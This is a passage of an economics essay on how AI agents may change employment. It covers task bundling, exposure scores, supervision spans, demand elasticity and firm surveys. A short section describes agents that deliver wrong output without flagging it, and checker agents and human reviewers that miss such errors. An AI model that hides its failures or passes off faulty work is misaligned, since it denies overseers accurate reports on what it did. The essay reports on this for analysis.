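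A firm may employ fewer people but pay those who remain more, because they do the tasks on which everything else depends. The gains may also go to someone else. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), firms change which tasks belong to which job after automation, which can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to supply it with work.

### What exposure scores miss

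Many forecasts of job loss start from an exposure score, which adds up the tasks in an occupation that AI could do or speed up. The most widely cited scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. They counted a task as directly exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes. They did not predict that exposed jobs would disappear, though people often take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of the job will soon vanish.

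Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The scores are calculated as if each task were independent, so they leave out how automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. For a forecast, the average share of exposed tasks matters less than which tasks limit output and whether people still do them.

This conclusion is more certain for the value of labour than for the number of jobs. In the four-task example, half the tasks are automated, so the score would be 50%. But if demand did not grow, the firm could manage with a quarter of its workers, a larger cut than the score suggests. Gans and Goldfarb's criticism therefore supports optimism about headcount only where sales or quality can grow.

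Exposure scores can also make a job look too safe. A long-haul truck driver scores low on most measures of exposure to language models, but the job consists largely of one task. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that explains the O-ring model, gives the example of a task that costs a firm $10 million to automate. The firm has a much stronger reason to spend the money if this is the last task people do in the job, because it then saves the entire wage, than if they still do 19 others and have to be paid. The essay contrasts the driver with a management consultant, who researches, analyses data, prepares slides, coordinates a team and persuades clients. AI could help with most of these tasks and the firm would still need the consultant.

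The same reasoning fits the customer service cases. Somebody who only answers simple refund questions has a narrow job, and Klarna and Salesforce gave that work to agents first. The reasoning also implies that job creation is more plausible in broad jobs than in office work generally.

A different link between tasks can delay the effect of automation. The working paper *Workflows and Automation* considers jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For example, reading the raw complaints might help a manager decide what to fix. Workers may then keep doing some tasks that a machine could handle, so automating the first few tasks changes output very little. Automating the rest of the related tasks has a larger effect.

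In his essay on the last tenth of a job, Gans still recommends using exposure scores to find where to look. To forecast from a score, he would also consider what expertise the remaining tasks need, whether workers do those tasks better with the time they save, how firms will redesign the job, and how much demand will grow.

### Whether people keep the last tasks

The O-ring result no longer holds when machines take over the last human task. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) states the general rule that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, but automating all of them lowers demand for human work.

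If machines do three tasks in the four-task example and a person does the fourth, the person adds 3 times the original output, compared with a fully automated job, when the machines' quality is 1/4. The person adds 16 times the original output when quality is 1/2, 27 times when it is 3/4 and nothing when it is 1. Because the worker's value rises for most of the way before falling to zero, rising pay is not a sign that a job is safe. Gans makes a related point that once full automation becomes credible, the employer has a better alternative in bargaining, even though the worker may be contributing more than ever.

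Forecasts for the whole economy also depend on whether they assume that some essential tasks will always need people. Autor's lectures describe work by Jones and Tonetti in which the tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and in one version of their model even infinitely productive AI in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If some tasks permanently need people, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100%. In Restrepo's model, where AI can do all valuable work, it approaches zero.

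Sceptics think agents will take those tasks too, and they can also point to how firms organise work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a single "chain", so comparing people with AI one step at a time can give the wrong answer about who will do each step. A firm might leave a middle step to an agent even though a person would do it slightly better, because the improvement wouldn't justify handing the work over and back. An agent may therefore take over steps that would stay with people if the firm used an assistant that stops after each one.

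Defenders of the job-creation view reply that some tasks will stay with people even if they are not technically difficult, because many decisions have no measurable right answer, such as which of two strategies a company should follow or how blunt to be with a client. Gans expects such judgement to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management. Without a clear test of success, it is hard to train an agent for this work and hard for a firm to know when it can stop checking the agent's decisions. But the need for judgement may protect people less than it seems to, since the GDPval results suggest that models can do well on professional work once a person has defined the task.

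Trust is another reason. Clark expects a surprisingly large amount of work to include parts that AI does badly or that customers prefer a person to do. Klarna's return to human agents suggests that this preference is real. But customers may not be willing to pay for it, and their habits could change as agents improve.

Accountability probably protects human work most firmly, because it does not depend on agents being worse at the work. An agent cannot lose a professional licence or pay damages, so clients, insurers and courts will want a person or a company to answer for a mistake. Firms may also need people for the cases that agents cannot finish. *The Last Human Gate* points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much the remaining ones cost. If an agent completes 90% of the cases but the other 10% used to take half the staff's time, half the work remains.

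Even so, a firm may not need many people to take responsibility for agents' work. One accountant could sign off a hundred sets of accounts prepared by agents, when preparing them once took a whole team. The more closely each set has to be read before signing, the more people the firm needs.

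## The case that agents shift work towards experienced staff without adding jobs

A third group of observers agrees that agents need supervision but doubts that firms will hire people to provide it. A supervisor has to answer an agent's questions and recognise its mistakes, and the people who can do that are mostly senior staff the firm already employs. In the claims firm described earlier, supervision takes 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time staff. If the firm has ten senior claims handlers who used to process claims themselves, they can take on all of it. Salesforce did something similar when it moved some of its existing support staff to the team that evaluates its agents' answers.

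On this view, which rests on a theory older than AI agents, adopting them changes the mix of jobs more than the number. Junior staff lose routine work, and senior staff spend more of the day on oversight and difficult cases.

### Firms as knowledge hierarchies

The economist Luis Garicano argues in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) that layers of staff make sense in a firm when it is difficult to match each problem with somebody who can solve it. Production workers then learn to deal with the common problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists. For example, a junior claims handler settles ordinary claims and takes the disputed ones to a senior colleague, who can spend the whole day on difficult cases.

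Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated from the earnings of American lawyers that this arrangement raises the industry's output by at least 30%.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a later version of the model with two layers, workers and solvers. A worker solves a share z of problems alone and takes the rest to a solver. Each question costs the solver h of the time that a worker spends on one problem, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A team of n workers therefore takes up h × n × (1 − z) of the solver's time. The solver is fully occupied when this equals 1, so the largest team one solver can support is:

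**n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))**

Economists call n the span of control.

### Better agents need fewer supervisors

The same formula gives a first estimate of how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose answering a question takes the supervisor a tenth of the time an agent needs for a task, so h = 0.1. One supervisor can then support 50 agents if they complete 80% of their tasks without help, and 200 if they complete 95%.

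If one person could supervise 50 agents, a firm with 1,000 agents would need 20 supervisors. If an improvement let each person supervise 200, the firm would need only five, and it would have to run 4,000 agents to keep all 20 busy. Supervisory jobs therefore grow only if the number of agents grows faster than the number each person can supervise.

The number of agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose more than sixtyfold between December 2025 and September 2026. But the demand for supervisors probably grew much less, because an agent that attempts a longer task produces more text without necessarily asking more questions.

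Counting agents can also mislead when the agents get faster. If an agent takes an hour over a task and a question takes six minutes, h is 0.1. If the agent later finishes the task in six minutes, h rises to 1 and a supervisor can support only five agents rather than 50, but those five complete as many tasks in an hour as the 50 did. The number of tasks per supervisor matters more for employment than the number of agents.

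The span may also have an upper limit. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, considers managers who use AI to coordinate their teams. AI can draft a newsroom's routine briefs, for example, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story. If each team member requires at least a share f of the manager's time for such decisions, the span cannot exceed 1/f. If f is 1%, a manager could support at most 100 people, however good the technology became.

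If each agent also needs some minimum attention, the number of supervisors would eventually rise in step with the number of agents. But Farach assumes this minimum rather than measuring it, and warns that the idea needs a separate test before it is applied to people who supervise agents.

Evidence on earlier uses of AI counts against the view that it favours senior staff. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which found that companies cut layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found in 2023 that the share of middle and senior employees fell in firms that invested in AI. Those firms invested before agents were widely used, so the pattern may not hold for agents.

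### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model as a technology that turns computing power into any number of identical agents, all able to solve the same share of problems. A firm can put agents to work under a human solver, or have an agent answer human workers' questions. It would never use agents in both roles, because the agent at the top couldn't solve any problem that the ones below couldn't.

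Autonomous AI can fill either role. AI that only assists can answer questions but cannot do the work itself. Who benefits depends on whether the AI is autonomous and how capable it is.

| Type of AI | Least knowledgeable people | Most knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, about as capable as workers | Lose, unless the AI is near the top of the workers' range | Gain |
| Autonomous, about as capable as solvers | Gain | Gain |
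| Able only to assist | Gain, and by more than with autonomous AI | May gain or lose, and do worse than with autonomous AI |

When autonomous AI is about as capable as workers, it does routine work cheaply and lowers their pay. The best solvers switch to supervising agents, and some of the better workers move up to be solvers. The remaining workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable solvers than before. This fits the third view well.

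This argument applies less well once AI is as capable as solvers. Workers can then get expert help cheaply from an agent, and the least knowledgeable solvers have to return to routine work. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose, even if they were among the firm's experienced staff.

Seniority alone may not be enough, because supervisors' pay in the model depends on how many more problems they can solve than their agents. An agent that solves a share z of problems costs z to rent, because that is what it could produce alone. If a supervisor can solve a share s, a team of n agents produces n × s and costs n × z, which leaves the supervisor with n × (s − z).

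If knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each solved problem is worth 1, a supervisor who can solve 99% of problems earns 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 with the weaker of the two agents described earlier and 200 × 0.04 = 8 with the better one. For a supervisor who can solve 96%, pay drops from 8 to 2. Both supervisors still earn more than they would by working alone, but as agents improve, a supervisor has to know a lot more than the agents for supervision to pay well.

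AI that only assists produces less total output than autonomous AI because some computing power stands idle. But it helps the least knowledgeable workers most, since it answers their questions without competing for their work. Ide and Talamàs use this result to explain why several experiments that tested AI assistants found that they helped weaker workers most. An agent that does the work itself could have the opposite effect.

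In his lectures, Autor calls the model "formally elegant" but "profoundly reductive", with its "relevance unclear". One simplification is that it ranks people and AI on a single scale, so anyone higher up can solve every problem that those below can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers AI that knows more than people about one subject and less about another. A person and an agent together may then solve problems that neither could solve alone. A supervisor would not need to be better than the agent at everything, which could open the role to people with less experience.

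### Whether the remaining tasks need more expertise

The effect on experienced staff also depends on which tasks agents take. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two groups of clerks who lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks mainly lost simple bookkeeping and still solved problems and made decisions. Stock and inventory clerks mainly lost their more expert tasks and still counted, stocked and weighed goods.

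| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly simple ones | Mostly expert ones |
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while stock and inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson explain this by who can enter each occupation, since everyone in a job has to be able to do all its remaining tasks. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. When it takes over the simple tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

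They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. To measure expertise without judging each task themselves, they looked for words in the task descriptions that are rare in ordinary English and typical of a particular field. Occupations whose tasks came to require more expertise tended to shrink and pay more, while those whose tasks came to require less tended to grow and pay less. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations shrinking when they lost tasks and growing when they gained them.

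Another plausible explanation, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge, is that accounting clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them to do all the bookkeeping they wanted. With agents, training could raise employment if a shortage of qualified people is holding it down, but not if firms simply do not want more of the work.

Experienced staff benefit only if agents take over the simple part of the job. A lawyer who no longer sorts documents but still advises clients is in the same position as the accounting clerks. If an agent drafts the advice and a person only collects the client's details and sends the result, the job no longer requires expertise, and the firm can give it to someone it pays less. Agents can do both simple and expert tasks, so they could raise the skill required in one occupation and lower it in another.

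### Checking only the end of a chain

Agents can also reduce supervision by doing several steps in a row. Demirer and colleagues illustrate their model of chained tasks with a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an agent does the middle three steps as one chain, the data scientist checks only the finished report. Checking takes the same effort whether the chain has two steps or three, although a longer chain is more likely to fail.

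Suppose each check takes ten minutes, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and it tries again whenever a check finds a mistake. Checking the three steps separately takes about 32 minutes on average. The agent gets all three steps right 86% of the time, so checking only the report takes about 12 minutes on average. Checking only the report saves checking time unless the agent's success rate on each step drops below about 58%.

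Savings of this kind could change who supervises the work. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that employed several highly skilled specialists and lost time whenever one handed work to another. With good enough AI, the firm might combine their steps into one chain and hire a single overseer, who may need less skill than the specialists did. Fewer people would then supervise, and they would not necessarily be the most experienced.

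To test the model, they combined lists of tasks in American occupations with Anthropic's data on how people use AI, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks done by AI tended to be next to each other in the sequence. AI did a smaller share of the work in occupations where the tasks suited to it were scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring tasks.

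These results support the idea that people hand over work in blocks. But the order of the tasks came from an AI model rather than from observations of workplaces, and the tests do not measure how many overseers firms employ or how skilled they are.

### Errors that agents do not report

Checking only the end of a chain works if an early mistake is visible there. But a report based on the wrong data can still be well written and internally consistent, so the reader may not notice anything wrong.

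The span formula has a similar gap because it counts only the problems an agent reports. In Garicano's model, workers who cannot solve a problem know this and ask for help. An agent may instead deliver a wrong answer without asking. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that such errors look just like correct output to anyone who does not know the subject.

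The formula can also include the time the supervisor spends checking finished tasks. Suppose h is still 0.1, and checking a task takes 5% of the time the agent spent on it. The table shows how many agents one person can then supervise.

| Finished tasks that the supervisor checks | Agent finishes 80% without asking | Agent finishes 95% without asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 200 |
| One in ten | 42 | 103 |
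| All | 17 | 19 |

If the supervisor checks everything, the better agent hardly increases the span, because an agent that asks fewer questions also finishes more tasks that need checking. The fourfold gain in the original formula requires the firm to trust the agent's finished work, so the number of supervisors a firm needs depends heavily on how much it checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question and says the answer will probably vary with the field and how serious mistakes would be.

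Unnoticed errors are common enough to matter. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and agents, and in 152 of them nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Because the collection contains only failures, it does not show how often agents make such errors.

Closer review of an agent's work doesn't always catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people who read a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who saw only the faster checking might give each supervisor more agents without realising that supervisors were still missing errors.

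Firms could save human hours by having a second agent do the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 44 runs in which the checking step approved faulty work. The original faults included wrong decisions, invented facts and misread information, so a good checker would have needed to look at different evidence in each case. A second agent adds little unless it looks beyond what the first one saw, for example by opening the customer's account to confirm that a refund went through.

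Senior staff may also lose some of the skill they need to check agents' work. Autor discusses a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else may explain the fall. If the effect is real, a firm that relies on experienced supervisors may have to keep giving them some of the work that agents could do.

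### Whether the number of jobs stays the same

The models explain why work might shift towards experienced staff, but they do not show that total employment would hold steady. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and agents together can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension, they let computing power exceed the available work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it cannot solve.

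Xu and colleagues instead assume that the firm's output stays fixed and that people check everything the AI does. In one of their numerical examples, checking a task takes 40% as long as doing it, and redoing a faulty one takes 80% as long. Suppose the same times apply in a firm with 100 junior workers and about 30 experts, where AI takes over the easier half of the tasks and gets one in ten of them wrong.

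The firm then needs 74 workers and about 23 experts. Because people have to check the AI's work, the number of workers falls by 26% rather than by half. The remaining junior jobs require more expertise, and the firm now wants workers who can solve 55% of problems alone, up from 41%. These workers ask fewer questions, so the firm needs fewer experts too.

How a firm uses AI affects whom it can hire. Xu and colleagues find that a firm can hire people with less knowledge than before if it gives workers an assistant that extends what they can do. They argue that recent falls in junior employment reflect firms' choice to automate work rather than an unavoidable effect of AI.

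Even the jobs of expert checkers may not last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a future firm with few middle managers or coordinators, in which a few directors set goals, agents do the work, and experts look for hidden errors and accept liability for the results. But each correction the experts make gives developers an example for training the next agent, so the experts gradually help to automate their own work.

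In the example with 100 workers and 30 experts, the firm would have to raise its output by about a third to employ as many people as before. It would then have almost the same number of jobs at each level, but the junior ones would be harder to get.

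## Does cheaper output bring enough new business to raise hiring?

The claims firm can keep all its staff only if customers want it to handle two and a half times as many claims as before.

For cheaper work to lead to hiring, human hours and cost per unit must fall, the firm must pass some of the saving on as a lower price, and customers must respond by buying more. Even then, the firm needs more people only if the extra sales require more hours than it saved.

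### How far the price has to fall

Suppose the claims firm works for insurers and charges them $50 a claim. Each claim takes an hour of human work, which costs $45, and the other $5 covers software, rent and profit. After the firm adopts agents, each claim takes 0.4 hours of human work, which costs $18. The agent adds $2, and the other $5 stays the same. The firm could then charge $25 and make the same profit on each claim.

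If the price elasticity of demand stays constant, the number of claims follows a simple rule:

**new claims ÷ old claims = (old fee ÷ new fee) ^ elasticity**

The firm needs 2.5 times as many claims (25,000 instead of 10,000) to restore its original human hours. If the fee halves, the number of claims is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity, so the elasticity has to be ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.3.

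If the firm passes on only half the saving, the fee falls by a quarter to $37.50. The old fee is then 1.33 times the new one, and the elasticity needed is 0.916 ÷ 0.288, or about 3.2.

The calculation uses logarithms because price cuts compound. Halving a price is equivalent to about 69 successive cuts of 1%, each of which would have to raise sales by about 1.3%. Cutting it by a quarter is equivalent to only 29 such cuts, so each would have to raise sales by more.

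| Share of the saving passed on | Fee per claim | Elasticity needed to restore 10,000 hours | Human hours a month if the elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $25.00 | 1.3 | 11,300 |
| Three quarters | $31.25 | 1.9 | 8,100 |
| Half | $37.50 | 3.2 | 6,200 |
| A quarter | $43.75 | 6.9 | 4,900 |
| None | $50.00 | No elasticity is enough | 4,000 |

If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the firm needs more people than before when it passes the whole saving on to customers, and about 40% fewer when it passes on half.

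How much of the saving from agents a claims-handling firm passes on to insurers depends largely on competition. If it is the only firm with agents, it can charge slightly less than its rivals and keep most of the saving. Even a small cut may raise its sales a lot, because insurers can switch to it from other firms. Once its rivals have agents too, competition pushes the fee down towards cost, but the firm no longer has a price advantage. Its sales then grow only if insurers as a whole want more claims handled.

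The example also favours hiring because wages make up nine tenths of the fee. If human work had cost $25 a claim and other costs had been $25, the same agent would cut the fee only to $37, even if the firm passed on the whole saving. The elasticity needed would then be about 3.0. When an insurer handles its own claims, the premium pays for more than handling, so customers might hardly notice the saving.

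### Growth that does not depend on price

A firm can also win business by doing the work better or faster. If quicker settlements brought the claims firm 50% more claims at any given fee, a lower fee would have to bring in only the rest of the growth. The elasticity needed would fall from 1.3 to about 0.7 if the firm passed on the whole saving, and from 3.2 to about 1.8 if it passed on half.

New products can add human hours even if the old business doesn't grow. The claims firm could replace its 6,000 lost hours by starting a fraud investigation service that handled 3,000 cases a month, if each case took two hours of human work.

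Better or additional output does not always reach customers. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), an interview study of companies that use Claude, describes an equipment manufacturer that took part. The manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages. The translation would have created jobs if the company had hired such staff, but it evidently did not expect the extra sales to justify hiring them.

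AI coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive at software firms, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The paper uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so the paper compares changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

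When firms used agents, code review held back output. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A firm with this problem has cheaper code but not much more software to sell, so customers have little reason to buy more. It might hire reviewers to clear the backlog, or it might produce less than its agents would allow.

### Textiles, steel and cars

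In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen traces employment and productivity in American cotton textiles, steel and car making over as much as two centuries. In all three industries, employment grew alongside productivity for decades, then fell while productivity kept rising.

During the nineteenth century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers increased. Because each yard took only a fiftieth as many hours to weave, total weaving hours could rise only if output grew more than fiftyfold.

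Bessen attributes the rise and fall in textile employment to changes in how much demand remained unmet. At the start of the nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that many people had very few clothes. When it became cheaper, they bought a second and third set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had as much cloth as they wanted and bought little more when the price fell further. The price elasticity of demand had dropped from above one to below one. From then on, the industry needed fewer workers with each gain in productivity.

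Steel and cars later went through the same stages. Households without a car bought their first when prices fell, but a household that already has two rarely buys a third just because cars are slightly cheaper.

Three industries are a small sample, and factors other than price also affected demand. America's population and incomes grew during the expansion, and imports displaced textile and steel workers during the decline. Still, Bessen's account explains both the rise and the fall in employment, which can't be explained by a general claim that machines destroy jobs or that new demand creates them.

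It also exposes a weakness in the claims calculation, which assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the fee falls. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 2 until the fee reaches $37.50 and 0.5 from there down to $25. Most of the new claims then come from the first half of the price cut. Claims rise to about 2.2 times their original number, and the firm needs roughly 8,700 human hours, fewer than it started with.

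Whether agents raise hiring depends largely on how much unmet demand there is for what they produce. Many small businesses would probably buy custom software or legal advice if the price fell far enough, but demand for processing insurance claims has little room to grow. If agents lower prices much faster than looms did, an industry could go from adding jobs to cutting them within a few years. That change took more than a century in textiles.

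### What happened to bank tellers

Bessen also collected the figures behind the bank teller example that Gans and Goldfarb use to illustrate their model. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he reports that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in the average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%.

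Together, the two figures imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%, from 20 to 18.6 (13 × 1.43) for each original branch. The new branches replaced most of the lost teller jobs, but not all. Nationally, teller employment held up into the late 2000s. Banks might have opened some of the new branches anyway, because states and Congress had relaxed the rules on where banks could operate.

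The number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2010, as customers moved to banking online and by phone. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still had other reasons to visit a branch. Banking apps remove most of those reasons. People on both sides of the debate over whether automation preserves jobs tend to cite only part of this history, either the recent fall or the decades before it when cash machines and tellers coexisted.

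The same difference could matter for agents. The number of small law offices may grow if agents make them cheaper to run, or shrink if clients can take their questions directly to an agent.

### Firms that invested in earlier AI

American companies that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster in both sales and employment, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues. They measured each company's investment by the share of its employees whose résumés showed AI skills. The growth came mainly through new and improved products.

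Fast-growing companies might simply have had more money to spend on AI. To account for this, Babina and colleagues used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to produce many AI graduates. The link between AI investment and growth remained, but the growth was concentrated among companies that were already large.

These companies are a poor guide to what agents will do, because they did not use AI mainly to save labour. Their sales and employment rose by similar proportions, and Babina and colleagues found little sign of higher sales per worker. Output grew while hours per unit stayed roughly the same, so the companies needed more people. The claims firm needs fewer hours for the same work, so it has to grow just to make up for the hours saved.

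*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, comes closer to studying labour-saving uses, and covers AI adopted between 2010 and 2023. They measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI at each firm by comparing descriptions of what the firm used AI for with the tasks of each occupation. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, they used differences in firms' earlier hiring practices.

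They found three effects, which together left total employment little changed:

- Demand fell for occupations whose tasks were heavily exposed on average, compared with less exposed occupations.
- For the same average exposure, demand held up better where AI affected a few tasks strongly and left the others alone, because workers could shift their effort to the others.
- Firms that became more productive grew, and this raised employment in all their occupations, including the exposed ones.

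The second effect resembles the "focus" mechanism in the O-ring model. The third, the productivity effect, offset most of the loss. This is probably the best evidence that growth can make up for automation by AI. But nearly all of the period studied came before agents, when AI mostly made predictions or sorted information and took over fewer of the steps in a job. A firm whose hours per unit fall by 5% needs only about 5% more sales to keep total hours the same, and many firms can manage that.

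### What finance chiefs expected at the end of 2025

Executives can say directly how much of a change they attribute to AI. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the firms were fairly small, with a median of 118 employees.

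Baslandze and colleagues calculated AI's effect on productivity by subtracting the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue. On this measure, revenue per employee rose by about 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts implied a further 1.8% in 2026. The researchers then compared firms by their reasons for investing in AI.

| Reason the firm rated as very or extremely important | Extra growth in revenue per employee, 2025 | Extra growth expected in 2026 |
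|---|---|---|
| Developing or improving products | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Reaching or serving customers | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Making production more efficient | None detected | 1.0 point |
| Reducing labour costs | None detected | None detected |

Firms that wanted better products or more customers reported larger gains in both years. Those that mainly wanted to cut labour costs did not, though labour savings mattered somewhat more at large firms. This supports the idea that AI can increase a firm's sales as well as reduce its costs. It does not show that the motive caused the gains, since a firm with a promising product may invest in AI to develop it and grow faster anyway. Revenue per employee also rises when a firm charges more.

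Revenue growth did not lead larger firms to expect more staff. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected a rise of less than 0.1%. Weighted to represent the American economy, the firms' answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, with an error range of 260,000 to 740,000. That is less than 0.4% of the workforce. About three quarters of the loss would be in finance and high-skill services.

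Executives also described which kinds of work AI would replace and which it would enhance. Half said AI would replace no roles or responsibilities at their firm, 44% named some it would replace, and the rest were unsure. For office and administrative jobs, they mentioned replacement twice as often as enhancement. For every ten mentions of enhancement, they mentioned replacement six times for computing jobs, three times for sales jobs, and about once for management jobs.

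The firms expected the share of routine clerical staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, partly offset by a rise in engineers, data analysts and other skilled technical staff. The largest firms expected to lose the most clerical jobs, while small firms expected stronger growth in technical jobs than large firms did. A clerk who loses a job at a large insurer would therefore often have to change both employer and occupation to benefit from that growth.

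All these figures cover AI in general, not just agents, and for most firms the investment was modest. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. That is enough for AI assistants for staff or a few agents, so it would be surprising if this spending had already changed employment much.

Executives in the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8% over three years but cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts fit together because the executives also expected productivity to rise by 1.4%, and output would have to rise by that much to keep everybody employed.

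### More output and less hiring at Anthropic's customers

Interviews give a closer view of how firms make these decisions. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including new companies built around AI, century-old manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, publishers and trucking companies. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make them representative.

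Of the uses of AI for which interviewees said whether and how they had helped, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Another 7% benefited employees directly, nearly all by relieving them of tedious work. Only 1% gave them more time off. Faisal reports that roughly half of the uses that increased output sped up or extended work the company already did, while the other half improved products and services or created new ones.

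Despite those figures, two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and fewer said it had led them to hire more. Only two described laying someone off because they had eliminated the position. Five others had dismissed employees who refused to use AI, and nine had cut back on outside contractors, according to Huxiu.

Neely (2026) explains in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. The head of engineering at a wellness company said the company had added a lot of capacity by buying AI tokens and no longer needed to hire as many people.

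Output can grow while hiring falls. For example, a company might have 100 employees, lose 15 of them each year, and expect to sell 10% more next year. Without AI it would need 110 people, so it would hire 25, including 15 to replace those who left. The table shows what happens if AI raises output per employee.

| Rise in output per employee | Staff needed | New hires | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
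| None | 110 | 25 | +10 |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | 92 | 7 | −8 |
| 30% | 85 | 0 | −15 |

Output rises by 10% in every row. With a 20% gain in output per employee, the company hires fewer than a third as many people as it had planned and ends up with eight fewer employees, but it lays nobody off. It would need layoffs only if the gain exceeded about 29%. Layoffs are therefore a poor early sign of how agents affect employment, because a growing company can at first respond by hiring less and not replacing everyone who resigns.

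AI can bring in new business and still reduce hiring. If better products raised the company's sales growth from 10% to 20%, and productivity also rose by 20%, the company would need 100 people and hire 15. That is eight more than if AI had raised productivity but not sales growth, and ten fewer than without AI. Its managers could truthfully say both that AI mainly helps them produce more and that it has reduced their hiring.

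One company in the study introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the following year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. If a company expects its workload to double and each reviewer can do twice as much, it needs hardly any new reviewers. But the gain was uneven. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers found it so hard to persuade staff to take on twice the work that they considered handing out gift cards. A company that cuts its hiring plan before it sees the time savings may have to hire after all.

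Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up on it, and it probably overstates how often companies benefit from AI. Anthropic also has an interest in the public seeing AI as a way to produce more rather than to cut staff, and managers may not want to tell a supplier about layoffs. The percentages count uses of AI, so a tool that saves one person an hour a week gets the same weight as an agent that does a department's work.

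The finding on hiring is harder to attribute to the vendor's interests, and other sources are consistent with it. Neely reports that in October 2026 the finance chief of ServiceNow, a business software company, told investors that because of efficiency gains "we're able to not hire as many people". *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found in payroll records that Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 also adjusted by hiring less, not through layoffs.

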